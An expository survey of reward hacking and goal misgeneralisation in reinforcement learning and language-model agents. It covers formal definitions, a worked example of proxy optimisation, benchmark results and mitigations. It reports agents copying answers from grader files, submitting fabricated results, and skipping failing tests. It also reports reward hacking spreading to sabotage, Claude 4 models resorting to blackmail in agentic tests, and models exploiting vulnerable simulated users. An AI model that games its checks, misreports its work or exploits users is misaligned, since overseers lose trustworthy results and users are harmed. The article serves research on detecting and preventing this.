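The first formal definition of reward hacking comes from Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. It compares a true reward with a proxy over a set of policies. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ under the true reward, and $J_2(\pi)$ its expected return under the proxy. The two rewards are *hackable* if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

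$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

Switching from $\pi'$ to $\pi$ then raises the proxy reward while making the real outcome worse. If the set contains no such pair of policies, the rewards are *unhackable*. An unhackable proxy may still give the same score to two policies when one is really better.

Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and bedroom but ignores the kitchen is unhackable if the robot always either cleans a room or leaves it alone. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms (1 against 0), although the owner values the other two more (2 against 1).

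Even the first proxy fails once the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans only the attic, half the time, averages 0.5 under both the proxy and the owner's reward. A robot that always cleans only the kitchen gets 0 from the proxy but is worth 1 to the owner, so the proxy ranks the two robots in the wrong order.

A reward is *trivial* if it gives every policy the same return, and two rewards are *equivalent* if they rank all policies in the same order. The main theorem is that any two non-trivial rewards that are unhackable over the set of all stochastic policies must be equivalent. A non-trivial proxy is therefore hackable if it simplifies the true reward in a way that changes the ranking.

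The reason is that expected return is linear in how often a policy does each thing. Let $F^{\pi}(s,a)$ be the expected discounted number of times that $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$. Then

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\, F^{\pi}(s,a).$$

Take a policy that gives every action some probability. Small changes to its probabilities can move these counts slightly in any direction that the environment allows. Among those directions, let $u_1$ be the one in which the true reward rises fastest and $u_2$ the one in which the proxy rises fastest, both with length 1. If they differ, consider a small step in the direction $d = u_2 - u_1$. The proxy changes in proportion to

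$$u_2 \cdot d = 1 - u_1 \cdot u_2 > 0,$$

and the true reward in proportion to

$$u_1 \cdot d = u_1 \cdot u_2 - 1 < 0.$$

The step raises one reward and lowers the other. Such a step exists unless $u_1 = u_2$, in which case the two rewards rank all policies the same way.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) extends this reasoning to flawed simulators. Even if developers have the right reward, when they train a system in an inaccurate model of its environment, some policies will almost always rank in the opposite order from how they would in the real environment.

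The problem remains even among good policies. The theorem still holds for the set of all policies that come close to the highest proxy reward, and for the set of all nearly deterministic policies. Skalse's later summary, *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, adds the set of policies sufficiently close to a given starting policy. A finite set of policies does allow unhackable proxies that are not equivalent to the true reward, unless the visit counts of all the policies in the set lie on a single line (*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* added this exception to the original result). But Skalse notes that such a proxy can be a slightly altered copy of the true reward, which is unlikely to be much use in practice.

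The theorem proves that a reversal exists but not that training will produce one, so developers also need to know how readily training moves towards a reversal. The theorem also covers harmless reversals. A dishwashing robot that solved climate change instead of washing dishes would earn a low proxy reward and a high true one, but nobody expects training to produce such a robot. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) rejects it as a test of whether a proxy is reasonable, and argues that a good definition should specify how low the true reward must fall before the behaviour counts as hacking.

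### A small change that turns honest work into gaming

Suppose the coding agent's reward is the share of tests that pass. An honest fix leaves some cases unhandled, so it earns 0.7 and is worth 0.7. Gaming the tests, for example by making the script skip failing tests, earns 1 but is worth only 0.1. A failed attempt earns 0 and is worth 0. Before reinforcement learning, the model fixes the bug honestly 90% of the time, games the tests 1% of the time and fails the other 9%.

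With a penalty of strength $\beta$ for drifting from the starting model, the best policy multiplies each starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. This gives:

| | Honest fix | Gaming | Failure | Proxy reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 90% | 1% | 9% | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| $\beta = 1$ | 93.9% | 1.4% | 4.7% | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| $\beta = 0.3$ | 96.2% | 2.9% | 0.9% | 0.70 | 0.68 |
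| $\beta = 0.1$ | 81.7% | 18.2% | under 0.1% | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| $\beta = 0.05$ | 18.2% | 81.8% | under 0.1% | 0.95 | 0.21 |

Weakening the penalty helps at first because the model turns failures into honest fixes. Once few failures are left, the model can raise the proxy only by replacing honest fixes with gaming. Developers who watched only the proxy would see it keep improving, from 0.64 to 0.95, while the true value ended at a third of its starting level.

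The change is abrupt because $\beta$ is in an exponent. The odds of gaming rather than fixing the bug honestly are

$$\frac{0.01}{0.90}\, e^{(1-0.7)/\beta}.$$

Halving $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.05 raises the exponential from about 20 to about 403, which takes gaming from 18% of attempts to 82%.

Researchers have seen this pattern in real training. Skalse and colleagues describe experiments from 2018 and 2022 in which the proxy reward and the true reward rose together until the true reward suddenly collapsed. Gao, Schulman and Hilton plotted the best-known curves for language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), using a separate reward model in place of human judgement. As they optimised harder against an imperfect copy of that model, the original model's score rose and then fell.

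### How often language-model agents exploit their graders

A language model can raise a proxy reward in many ways. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), sorts them by what the model exploits. The model may pad its answers because longer ones score better, invent the reasoning behind a correct answer, appeal to the biases of an AI judge, or tamper with the tests and logs. Tampering is a particular concern with coding agents, because they can edit files and run commands.

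*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measured how often agents take such shortcuts when an honest solution is available. It tested 13 models on data processing, log analysis, code optimisation and file reconstruction in a sandbox without network access. The instructions did not mention monitoring. A grader outside the sandbox recomputed the answers, and a rule-based detector searched the command log for exploits. A run could count as both correct and exploitative.

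Finding certain identifiers in a 50 MB log takes about eight tool calls if done honestly. Given this task, OpenAI's o3 found an index file that belonged to the grader and copied the answers from it in two calls. Asked to train and evaluate a small machine-learning model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the script that checks submissions, found that it never loads the trained model, and submitted made-up results with an empty model file. The submission passed that check but failed when the results were later recomputed on hidden data.

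Each task also had a harder version with more data, tighter limits and additional checks, but the same opportunities to cheat. These are the exploit rates for some of the models:

| Model | Standard tasks | Harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6% | 9.7% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
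| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

All 13 models hacked at a higher rate on the harder tasks, although the increases for the two Claude models are too small to be significant on their own. A successful honest solution took a median of 23 tool calls on the harder tasks and 12 on the standard ones. Thaman concludes that models hack more when honest work takes much more effort than the shortcut. A low hacking rate on easy tasks is therefore weak evidence that the rate will be low on hard ones.

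Exploit rates also rose sharply when agents had to complete five steps in a row. The fifth step is the first that the grader checks against data the agent cannot see, so the agent can no longer verify its own work. Where models showed their reasoning, 72% of exploits came with an explicit justification, often that the shortcut was more efficient. Monitoring the reasoning for explicit justifications would miss the other 28%.

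The two DeepSeek models share an architecture and pretraining, but V3 then had mainly supervised fine-tuning, whereas R1-Zero went straight to reinforcement learning. R1-Zero's higher hacking rate, 13.9% against 0.6% for V3, suggests that reinforcement learning encourages hacking. But V3 was also trained on demonstrations that R1-Zero did not receive, and these may have taught it to complete tasks without hacking.

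The smallest rates are hard to interpret. Thaman describes ten instances of each six-step job, or 60 steps, so a single exploit would give a rate of 1.7%, yet he reports rates as low as 0.3% for some kinds of job. The large differences between models are more informative. None of the models is newer than late 2025, so the figures do not cover the best agents of late 2026.

### Watching the gap open during training

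To find out whether training on a proxy causes hacking, researchers need to compare a model before and after training, and to know the true reward. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, met both needs with the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small games from 2017. The games that test for reward hacking each have an observed reward, which the agent receives, and a hidden one that measures what the designers wanted. The researchers presented the games to language models as text, without stating the goal.

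In Boat Race, the designers want the agent to complete laps of a track, but the observed reward comes from crossing arrow tiles in the right direction. GPT-5-mini, with no training on the game, often stepped back and forth over one arrow, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps. The models had to guess the goal, so failures like GPT-5-mini's could be misunderstandings. Telling a related model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps raised its hidden reward from −9.06 to 21.96, so part of its failure was confusion. It still scored far below the 48.42 that the Thinking model reached without being told.

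The researchers then trained four Qwen2.5 models, from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the observed reward. After training, all four moved back and forth over a single arrow in Boat Race. The two largest reached an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden reward near 0. Before training, all four models had done badly on both the observed and hidden rewards, with no comparable gap between the two rewards.

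In Absent Supervisor, a short route crosses a penalty tile, but the observed reward includes the penalty only while a supervisor is present. The 14-billion-parameter model reached an observed reward of about 40 and a hidden reward of about 25. This gap was narrower than in the smaller models, but it remained after training.

Çağatan and Zhao blame a lack of exploration. The models could read the grid well enough to find a rewarding trick immediately, so they never tried the intended behaviour, and training cannot reinforce what a model never does. Neither giving separate credit to each step nor providing a longer history of past moves helped. Prompting the models to explore delayed the exploit but didn't prevent it. Rewarding randomness in the outputs either changed nothing or made the text incoherent.

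The reward may also contribute to the failure in Boat Race. The untrained Thinking model completed laps and earned an observed reward of 24.07, while the trained models earned 22 by going back and forth. Even if a model had tried a lap, this small difference would have done little to favour laps over going back and forth.

These are small models in very simple games, and Çağatan and Zhao say the results have not yet been shown to carry over to coding agents. But comparing the models before and after training supports a causal claim that the benchmark of finished models cannot support.

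### Does learned hacking spread to other misconduct?

A model that learns to skip failing tests might learn only that, or it might also learn to look for loopholes everywhere or to behave like an assistant that doesn't care what its users want. In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Taylor and colleagues fine-tuned models on many low-stakes examples of reward hacking. According to Thaman's summary, the models then hacked in new settings and sometimes behaved harmfully in ways unrelated to the examples.

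Those models copied examples of hacking, but MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2025 that wider misconduct, including sabotage, can also appear when a model learns to hack during reinforcement learning on coding tasks. The researchers had described the hacks beforehand in generated documents or in the prompt, so the model did not have to discover them unaided. Ordinary safety training on chat-like prompts then removed the misconduct from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained when the model acted as an agent.

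*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) examines misconduct that appears only in some settings. It builds on the earlier discovery of *emergent misalignment*, in which models fine-tuned only to write insecure code also gave dangerous medical advice and lied about facts. The researchers tested three ways to prevent or remove emergent misalignment.

One approach is to dilute the bad examples with good ones. GPT-4o trained on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations gave misaligned answers to standard test questions less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code. But when a system prompt required answers formatted as Python strings, a model trained on just 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time, though the questions were still not about programming. The format had become a cue for bad behaviour,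 much as LaTeX became a cue for Tülu 3 to use sympy.

Training on good examples after the bad ones worked better. After 10,000 helpful conversations, GPT-4o's misalignment rate was close to zero on the standard questions. With the Python format it was 0.41%, which is still low but about ten times the rate without that format.

The third method, *inoculation prompting*, gives the model an innocent explanation for the bad behaviour. During training, developers add an instruction that permits or requests the behaviour, such as a statement that reward hacking is allowed on this task, and they leave it out when they deploy the model. The model can then treat the behaviour as following an unusual instruction, which makes it less likely to become a worse assistant in general. Written reasons also changed what models learned in the experiments on boxed answers and ethical advice, though the examples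 there were good ones.

MacDiarmid and colleagues reported that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75–90% in Anthropic's reinforcement learning, and that Anthropic had begun to use it in training Claude. Dubiński and colleagues confirmed that it works on standard tests but found that the inoculating instruction can trigger the behaviour it was meant to prevent. In one experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, all with the same unusual formatting, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. When prompts used that formatting, models trained without inoculation said their name was Hitler 31% of the time. Most models trained with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing gave that name at most 1% of the time. Putting the instruction back raised the figure to nearly 100%. For some models, an instruction *never* to adopt unexpected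 characters also triggered the behaviour.

The effect is weaker in conditions closer to Anthropic's. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, with an inoculating instruction that asked for them. After training on answers written by another model, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned responses to other questions 21.6% of the time when the instruction was repeated. After training on its own answers, as in reinforcement learning, it did so 11.6% of the time, and instructions with similar or opposite meanings no longer had any effect. Including written reasoning in the training data also lowered DeepSeek-V3.1's rate under the original instruction from 6.3% to 3.1%.

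These experiments used small-scale supervised training, so they don't show how strong such triggers are in a model trained by reinforcement learning. Inoculation also doesn't stop the model from learning the hack, because the grader still rewards it. Developers who use inoculation still need to fix the grader, and they should test the model with prompts that resemble the training instruction.

### Better graders

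The remedy with the best evidence is repairing the grader and its surroundings. Thaman reran his benchmark after tightening checks on outputs, protecting files, randomising intermediate results and restricting access to files that the task did not require. The average exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while task success fell only slightly, from 83.2% to 82.8%. Protecting the evaluation files and outputs was the most effective single change, followed by restricting file access.

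A grader can be useful without being perfect, even though the theorem shows that any grader that falls short of the true reward leaves some reversal in place. In the worked example, if a better grader gave gaming 0.6 instead of 1, gaming would score below an honest fix, so weakening the drift penalty would make gaming rarer. Developers need the grader to rank honest work above the exploits the model can find. Models will find more exploits as they improve, and Thaman expects each round of repairs to achieve less unless evaluators keep up.

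Weaker mathematical guarantees are easier to obtain. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves, under its own assumptions, that the best policy for a repaired reward is no worse than a chosen reference policy when both are judged by the true reward. The repaired reward may still rank other policies in the wrong order.

### Limiting how far and in which direction the model moves

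Developers can penalize a model for drifting from its starting point without knowing what the exploit is. In the worked example, $\beta = 0.3$ is a good choice, but the developers can see that only from the column of true values. If they could measure true value throughout training, they could use it as the reward. In practice, they can check it on a small sample and stop training when it begins to fall.

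Starting with a model that rarely hacks is not enough protection either. If the agent initially gamed the tests 0.01% of the time, it would do so in about 4% of attempts at $\beta = 0.05$, but 71% at $\beta = 0.03$. Çağatan and Zhao used a drift penalty in their gridworld training, and the models still hacked. A stronger penalty might have stopped them, but it would also have held back useful learning.

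In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) limit the direction in which a model's parameters change during training. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems that contained a loophole. In runs where the model exploited the loophole, the main direction of parameter change shifted more between steps 20 and 80 than in clean runs. This doesn't prove that the shift causes reward hacking, but it suggested that limiting the shift might prevent it.

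They first fine-tune the model briefly on clean examples and find the $K$ main directions in which this changes each weight matrix. During reinforcement learning, they replace each gradient $G$ with

$$G^{\parallel} = U\Lambda U^{\top} G,$$

where the columns of $U$ are the clean directions and $\Lambda$ gives more weight to the larger ones. Any part of the update that points elsewhere disappears.

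With ordinary reinforcement learning, the true reward peaked at 0.505, fell to 0.190 after one pass through the data and reached 0 after two. With five clean directions, it peaked at 0.530 and was still 0.529 after two passes. Two existing methods for steadier training delayed the collapse, but the true reward still ended at 0.

Most of the new method's benefit comes from avoiding the collapse, since its peak is close to that of ordinary training. Developers with a reliable, loophole-free test could have stopped ordinary training at 0.505. The new method is more attractive to developers without such a test, though they would still need clean examples and a suitable number of directions. It also wouldn't block a hack that uses the same directions as honest work. The study is preliminary and covers one small model and one loophole.

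### Treating the reward as evidence

All these remedies still take the number from the grader at face value. *Inverse reward design*, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017, turns their view of a reward as evidence of its designer's wishes into a calculation. If the designer wrote the reward $\tilde r$ for an environment $\tilde M$ and checked that it worked there, the method assumes that

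$$P(\tilde r \mid r^{\star}, \tilde M) \propto \exp\big(\alpha\, J_{r^{\star}}(\pi_{\tilde r};\, \tilde M)\big).$$

Here $r^{\star}$ is a candidate for the true reward, and $J_{r^{\star}}(\pi_{\tilde r}; \tilde M)$ is the return under that candidate when a system optimises $\tilde r$ in the design environment. $\alpha$ measures how carefully the designer chose $\tilde r$. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each candidate.

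Two candidate goals for the coding agent are "the bug is fixed" and "the tests pass". The developers wrote their reward for repositories where the agent cannot edit the tests and the tests pass exactly when the bug is fixed. In those repositories, any given policy earns the same return under either goal, so the stated reward is no evidence for one over the other.

Suppose the agent can edit the tests in a repository, and the developers are equally likely to want passing tests or to want the bug fixed. Editing the tests is worth 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, for an average of 0.5. An honest attempt that succeeds 70% of the time is worth 0.7 either way, so the agent should make the honest attempt even without a rule against editing tests.

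This conclusion depends on the agent's prior. If the agent started out 80% sure that the developers wanted passing tests, editing the tests would have an expected value of 0.8, higher than that of the honest attempt. An agent that judges each action by its worst plausible value would still fix the bug. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used cautious planning for this reason, but too much caution can stop a system from doing anything unfamiliar.

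The method also needs a list of candidate rewards that includes the right one, and a record of the environments the designer had in mind. The system then has to work out how it would have behaved under many other rewards, which takes a lot of computation when each one means training a large network. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea in small simulated worlds, so its value for training language models remains unproven. Developers can still use part of it with little effort, by recording where they checked a reward and being suspicious of high scores elsewhere.

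## How does the choice of training environment shape what is learned?

A reward affects training only through what the system does, so the choice of training environments also shapes what it learns. By choosing environments, developers decide three things, often without meaning to. The first is which actions are possible. The second is which features occur together. If two features always do, nothing in training shows which one the reward was for. The third is which tasks have an honest solution. If a task has none, the system can earn reward only by doing something the developers didn't want.

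### Making an action impossible

Developers who want the coding agent to work out its own fixes instead of copying existing ones can either penalise copying or remove anything it could copy. *Maco-RL* (2026) removed the copies after its models had found several. On one task, a model looked up the official fix in the repository's version history, and on another, it took finished code from a leftover build folder. The developers deleted the history that revealed fixes, the build leftovers and spare copies of the target projects. They also restored the original test files so that an agent's edits to the tests could not affect its score.

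Removing existing solutions from the training environments prevents copying there as well as a rule that the agent always obeys. But the agent learns only to fix bugs when there is no solution to find. It does not learn to leave existing solutions alone, and in a repository with its full history it may well look for one. To teach restraint, developers would have to leave a solution where the agent can find it on some tasks and give no reward for copying it, which requires a grader that can recognise a copy.

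### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a simple platform game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on a version where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The levels varied in other ways, so the agent could not memorise a sequence of moves. The agent earned a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else.

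The agent learned to reach the coin reliably. The researchers then moved the coin to random places in new levels. The agent still jumped over obstacles and avoided enemies, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

This is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent in new situations competently pursues a goal that coincided with the intended one only in training. It differs from reward hacking because the reward was correct. The developers wanted the agent to get the coin, and they rewarded it for doing so. Rewriting the reward function would not have helped, because "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward in every training level.

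An agent that runs to the right will sometimes hit the coin by accident, so its success rate can understate the failure. In a later retest, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels with a randomly placed coin, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. This small advantage could come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. The agent did not seek out the coin, and it kept moving to the right after passing it.

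When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels, the agent went for the coin far more often in the new levels. As with the true-premise questions that Murray and colleagues added to Tülu 3's data, a few cases that fit only one of the two explanations had more effect on what the model learned than the many cases that fit both.

But a few such cases are not always enough. The researchers also trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze, and it learned to go to the corner. When they varied the cheese's position within a region around that corner, the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large. Heading for the corner first is still a good strategy when the cheese is always nearby.

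In another maze, the target was a yellow diagonal line. The researchers then offered the agent a yellow gem and a red line, and it chose the gem 89% of the time. Either choice was consistent with the training, which hadn't shown whether colour or shape mattered. Developers who wanted the agent to seek lines would have needed to include yellow objects of other shapes that earned no reward.

### When is it the goal that fails?

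A system can also do badly in a new situation because it no longer knows what to do. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, define the difference with a test of what the model *could* do. They call a model capable of a task if a little tuning, such as a better prompt or brief fine-tuning, makes it do the task well. Goal misgeneralisation occurs in a new setting when three things are true:

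- The model has the capabilities that the intended goal requires.
- Its behaviour does not fit the intended goal.
- Its behaviour does fit some other goal.

The definition does not require the model to represent a goal or to want anything. Langosco and colleagues use a version that instead depends on whether the behaviour is better explained as the pursuit of some reward than as the output of an arbitrary policy, with no separate test for whether the agent could have done what was intended.

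In one example from Shah and colleagues, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. During training, an expert bot visited them in that order, and the agent learned to follow it. The researchers then replaced the expert with a bot that always went in a wrong order. The agent followed the new bot skilfully around the obstacles and collected one penalty after another, even though its input included its own past reward. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. This capability failure did less harm because an agent that does nothing usually scores around zero.

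Even the length of training episodes can lead an agent to learn the wrong goal. Shah and colleagues trained an agent in a small grid game where it earned reward for collecting apples, lost reward when monsters caught it, and could pick up shields for protection. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were almost always present, so shields were usually useful. In 200-step episodes, the monsters were often gone after a while, but the agent kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. An agent trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200-step episodes. Shields never earned reward in themselves, but the 25-step episodes included too few situations without monsters for the agent to learn to stop collecting them.

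Language models can make the same kind of mistake from examples in a prompt. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples of evaluating expressions such as $x + y - 3$. Every example had two unknowns, and in each one the model asked the user for their values. When the researchers then asked it to evaluate 6 + 2, it asked, "What's 6?" The prompt included a written instruction to give the answer once all the variables were known, but this was not enough to overcome the pattern in the examples.

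*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) applies the CoinRun design to language-model training by always putting the correct answer in position A. The trained models favoured that position, including on data they had never trained on. Further training with unbiased data reversed this shift unevenly.

### Searching for the levels that matter

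In CoinRun, the researchers knew which two features to separate. Developers usually don't, so they need a way to find informative environments without having to identify in advance the wrong goal a system might learn.

Suppose the coin lies elsewhere in 1% of training levels, reaching it earns a reward of 1, and an agent that always goes right misses it in those levels.

| Policy | Coin at the right end | Coin elsewhere | Average return | Worst-case regret |
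|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the coin | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Go right | 1 | 0 | 0.99 | 1 |

Going right loses only 0.01 on average. Training rarely finds the exact best policy, so a difference this small may not matter to the result. *Regret* is the difference between what a policy earns in a particular level and what the best policy for that level would earn. If $\theta$ is a level and $V(\pi;\theta)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ in it, then

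$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta).$$

In levels where the coin has moved, going right has a regret of 1, the highest possible. *Minimax regret* means choosing the policy whose highest regret in any level is as low as possible. To train towards such a policy, developers pair the agent with an adversary, a program that looks for the levels where the agent's regret is highest. If the agent ignores the coin, the adversary can keep moving the coin until the agent stops ignoring it.

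An adversary that looked only for low scores would not work. If some levels contain a coin behind a solid wall, every policy scores 0 there, so every policy has the same worst-case score. An adversary that looked for high regret would avoid this problem, because regret is 0 in levels where no policy could have done better.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, prove two theorems about this difference. They call a level *distinguishing* if some policy that is best for the wrong goal performs badly on the true one. Let $\alpha$ be the share of training levels that are distinguishing, and scale returns to lie between 0 and 1. The first theorem concerns training that reaches an average return within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. If $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, a policy that pursues the wrong goal everywhere can meet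 this standard, because it loses nothing in the other levels and at most 1 in each distinguishing level, for an average loss of at most $\alpha$. If distinguishing levels are common after deployment, the same policy can do much worse.

The second theorem is that a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the minimax-regret optimum loses at most $\varepsilon$ on average under *any* mixture of the levels. Because the policy can see which level it is in, a single policy could act perfectly in all of them, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is 0. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of that has regret of at most $\varepsilon$ in every level, and therefore in any mixture of levels.

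In the example, a network that learns "go right" can come within 0.01 of the best average return, but not within 0.01 of the lowest worst-case regret. The first theorem shows only that average-return training permits this mistake. Whether it happens also depends on which goal is easier for the network to learn.

### How well the search works in practice

No training method finds the minimax-regret policy exactly. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020) introduced an approximation in which two agents play the same level, and the adversary looks for levels where the second agent does much better than the first. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used later methods that store levels where the agent's estimated regret is high and train the agent on them. One method draws the stored levels from the ordinary training levels, and a more advanced one also makes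 small edits to the stored levels.

The researchers tested these methods in three maze games. In one, the cheese is usually in the top left corner, and in another it is usually on a dish. The third has keys and chests. Its ordinary levels have many chests and few keys, and its distinguishing levels have the reverse, so an agent may learn to collect keys it will never need. They varied the share of distinguishing levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10.

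Ordinary training on random levels needed about 10% distinguishing levels to learn the right goal in the corner and key games, and about 1% in the dish game, so the 2% that was enough in CoinRun is not a general threshold. In the corner game, every regret-based method succeeded with 1%. The best combination, which used edited levels and calculated the exact best score for each level, succeeded in all three games at every nonzero share tested. Calculating that score is possible in small mazes but not in most real tasks.

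The more realistic estimate of regret compares the agent's recent average score with its highest score so far in the same level. In the key game, the editing method did worse with this estimate than training on random levels did. Chests are scarce in the distinguishing levels, so the agent rarely scores well there by chance. If it has never scored well in a level, the estimate treats its poor score as the best available. The estimated regret is then low, which steers the adversary away from the levels it should be finding.

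The methods that only stored levels also failed when distinguishing levels were too rare to turn up. Methods that edited levels could succeed even then, but only if the edits could create such levels, for example by moving the cheese, so someone still has to decide what can vary.

Always training on the levels with the highest regret can also hold learning back. Suppose the agent can open only one of two doors and cannot see which hides the coin. The best it can do is guess, which leaves an expected regret of 0.5 wherever the coin is. An adversary that always picks the highest regret will keep sending the agent to the doors, even if it could still improve in levels where its regret is 0.4. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, found that learning does stagnate in this way, and proposed a refinement that lets it continue on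 the other levels. Regret is also still difficult to estimate. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, report that existing estimates fail to identify challenging levels, especially in larger environments, and offer an improved estimate.

All of this assumes that the reward is also correct in the unusual levels. For the coding agent, a human fix shows that a score of 1 is possible, so the agent's regret on a bug is 1 minus its pass rate. But if the agent passes by gaming the tests, its measured regret is 0, and the adversary gets no reward for choosing that bug.

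### Tools that nobody needs

When Anthropic trained the Claude 4 models, most of the safety training consisted of ordinary chats without tools. Kutasov and colleagues think this is the main reason the models resorted to blackmail and sabotage in Anthropic's agentic tests. In their view, the models had learned how to behave in a chat, and in situations unlike a chat they fell back on what they had learned in pretraining about AI characters in stories. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, which suggests that its good behaviour depended partly on the name.

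To test whether more variety would help, researchers took reinforcement learning environments in which a user makes a harmful request and changed everything except the user's message. They added tool descriptions and replaced short or missing system prompts with longer, more varied ones, some of which described circumstances that supposedly made it acceptable to help. The tools were never useful for the request, and the model was always talking to a person, so the new environments still did not look much like the agentic tests.

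Mixing these environments with the plain ones made the model improve faster on the agentic tests. Kutasov and colleagues call the reduction in misalignment substantial in their introduction but small but significant in their detailed results, and the second description is safer. They changed the tools and the prompts together, so it is unclear which mattered more. A natural explanation, as with CoinRun, is that if a model is trained to refuse only with plain chats, "refuse harmful requests" and "refuse harmful requests in plain chats" fit the training equally well. Including tools in the training environments, even unused ones, distinguishes between these two rules.

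### When the same kind of reward produces different habits

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, compared environments that differ in how they present the user and the model's role. They trained 11 chat models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, to please simulated users. Half the users were "gameable", meaning they would reward responses that were bad for them. One, an aspiring fashion model, wanted encouragement to take up smoking to stay thin. The other half preferred sound advice. The reward did not force the models to do harm, because they could also please gameable users in harmless ways, such as asking them questions.

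A separate language model rated how much each response exploited the user. The researchers measured how much higher these ratings were for gameable users than for other users, then calculated the rank correlation between this gap and model size. A correlation of +1 would mean that the gap always grew as models got larger, and −1 that it always shrank.

| Environment | Model's role | How gameable users can be recognised | Correlation with size |
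|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Therapist | The prompt describes them | −0.84 |
| Advice | General assistant | Their writing style | +0.81 |
| Politics | General assistant | Their writing style | +0.72 |

The therapy and advice environments both involve users who are considering something harmful, yet larger models were safer in the therapy environment and more dangerous in the advice environment. To find out why, Eshuijs and colleagues changed the advice environment step by step. Telling the model that it was a therapist removed the positive correlation between model size and harmful behaviour. Adding an explicit description of the user's vulnerability made little reliable difference. When they also removed the differences in writing style, the correlations came close to those in the therapy environment. They conclude that larger models respond better to explicit reasons for caution, but are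 also better at noticing and exploiting a user who wants approval.

They also trained two models that had not been through chat and safety training. In the therapy environment, these models exploited gameable users about as much as the smallest chat models did, while chat models of the same size showed little or no exploitation. This suggests that chat and safety training, and not size alone, protected the chat models, though chat models differ from untuned ones in more than safety. The researchers made this comparison only in the therapy environment, so they have shown that the effect of model size changes direction with the environment, but not whether the effect of safety training does too.

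The protection comes from limited exploration, because a model that almost never encourages smoking has little chance to learn that doing so is rewarded. But a model's responses before training don't show how well protected it is. Three of the Qwen models began therapy training with no measurable gap, and one of them later exploited gameable users more than the two smallest models did. The users were simulated and the models were small, so these results may not hold for real users or the largest systems.

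### Broken and impossible tasks

Developers now build training tasks by the hundred thousand, mostly with automatic tools, and many of the tasks are faulty. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) describes an audit of three collections of tasks for agents that work through a command line. A language model compared each task's instructions, its environment and the test that assigns the reward:

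| Collection | No fault found | Test too weak |
|---|---|---|
| TMax | 35.8% | 40.4% |
| TermiGen | 10.1% | 51.4% |
| TerminalTraj-5k | 3.3% | 67.2% |

In another 19.6% of the TermiGen tasks, the instructions or the test relied on something missing from the environment, such as a file, so the agent could not complete the task as written. Some tasks in such collections also give the answer away. The auditing model made mistakes in both directions, so these figures are rough.

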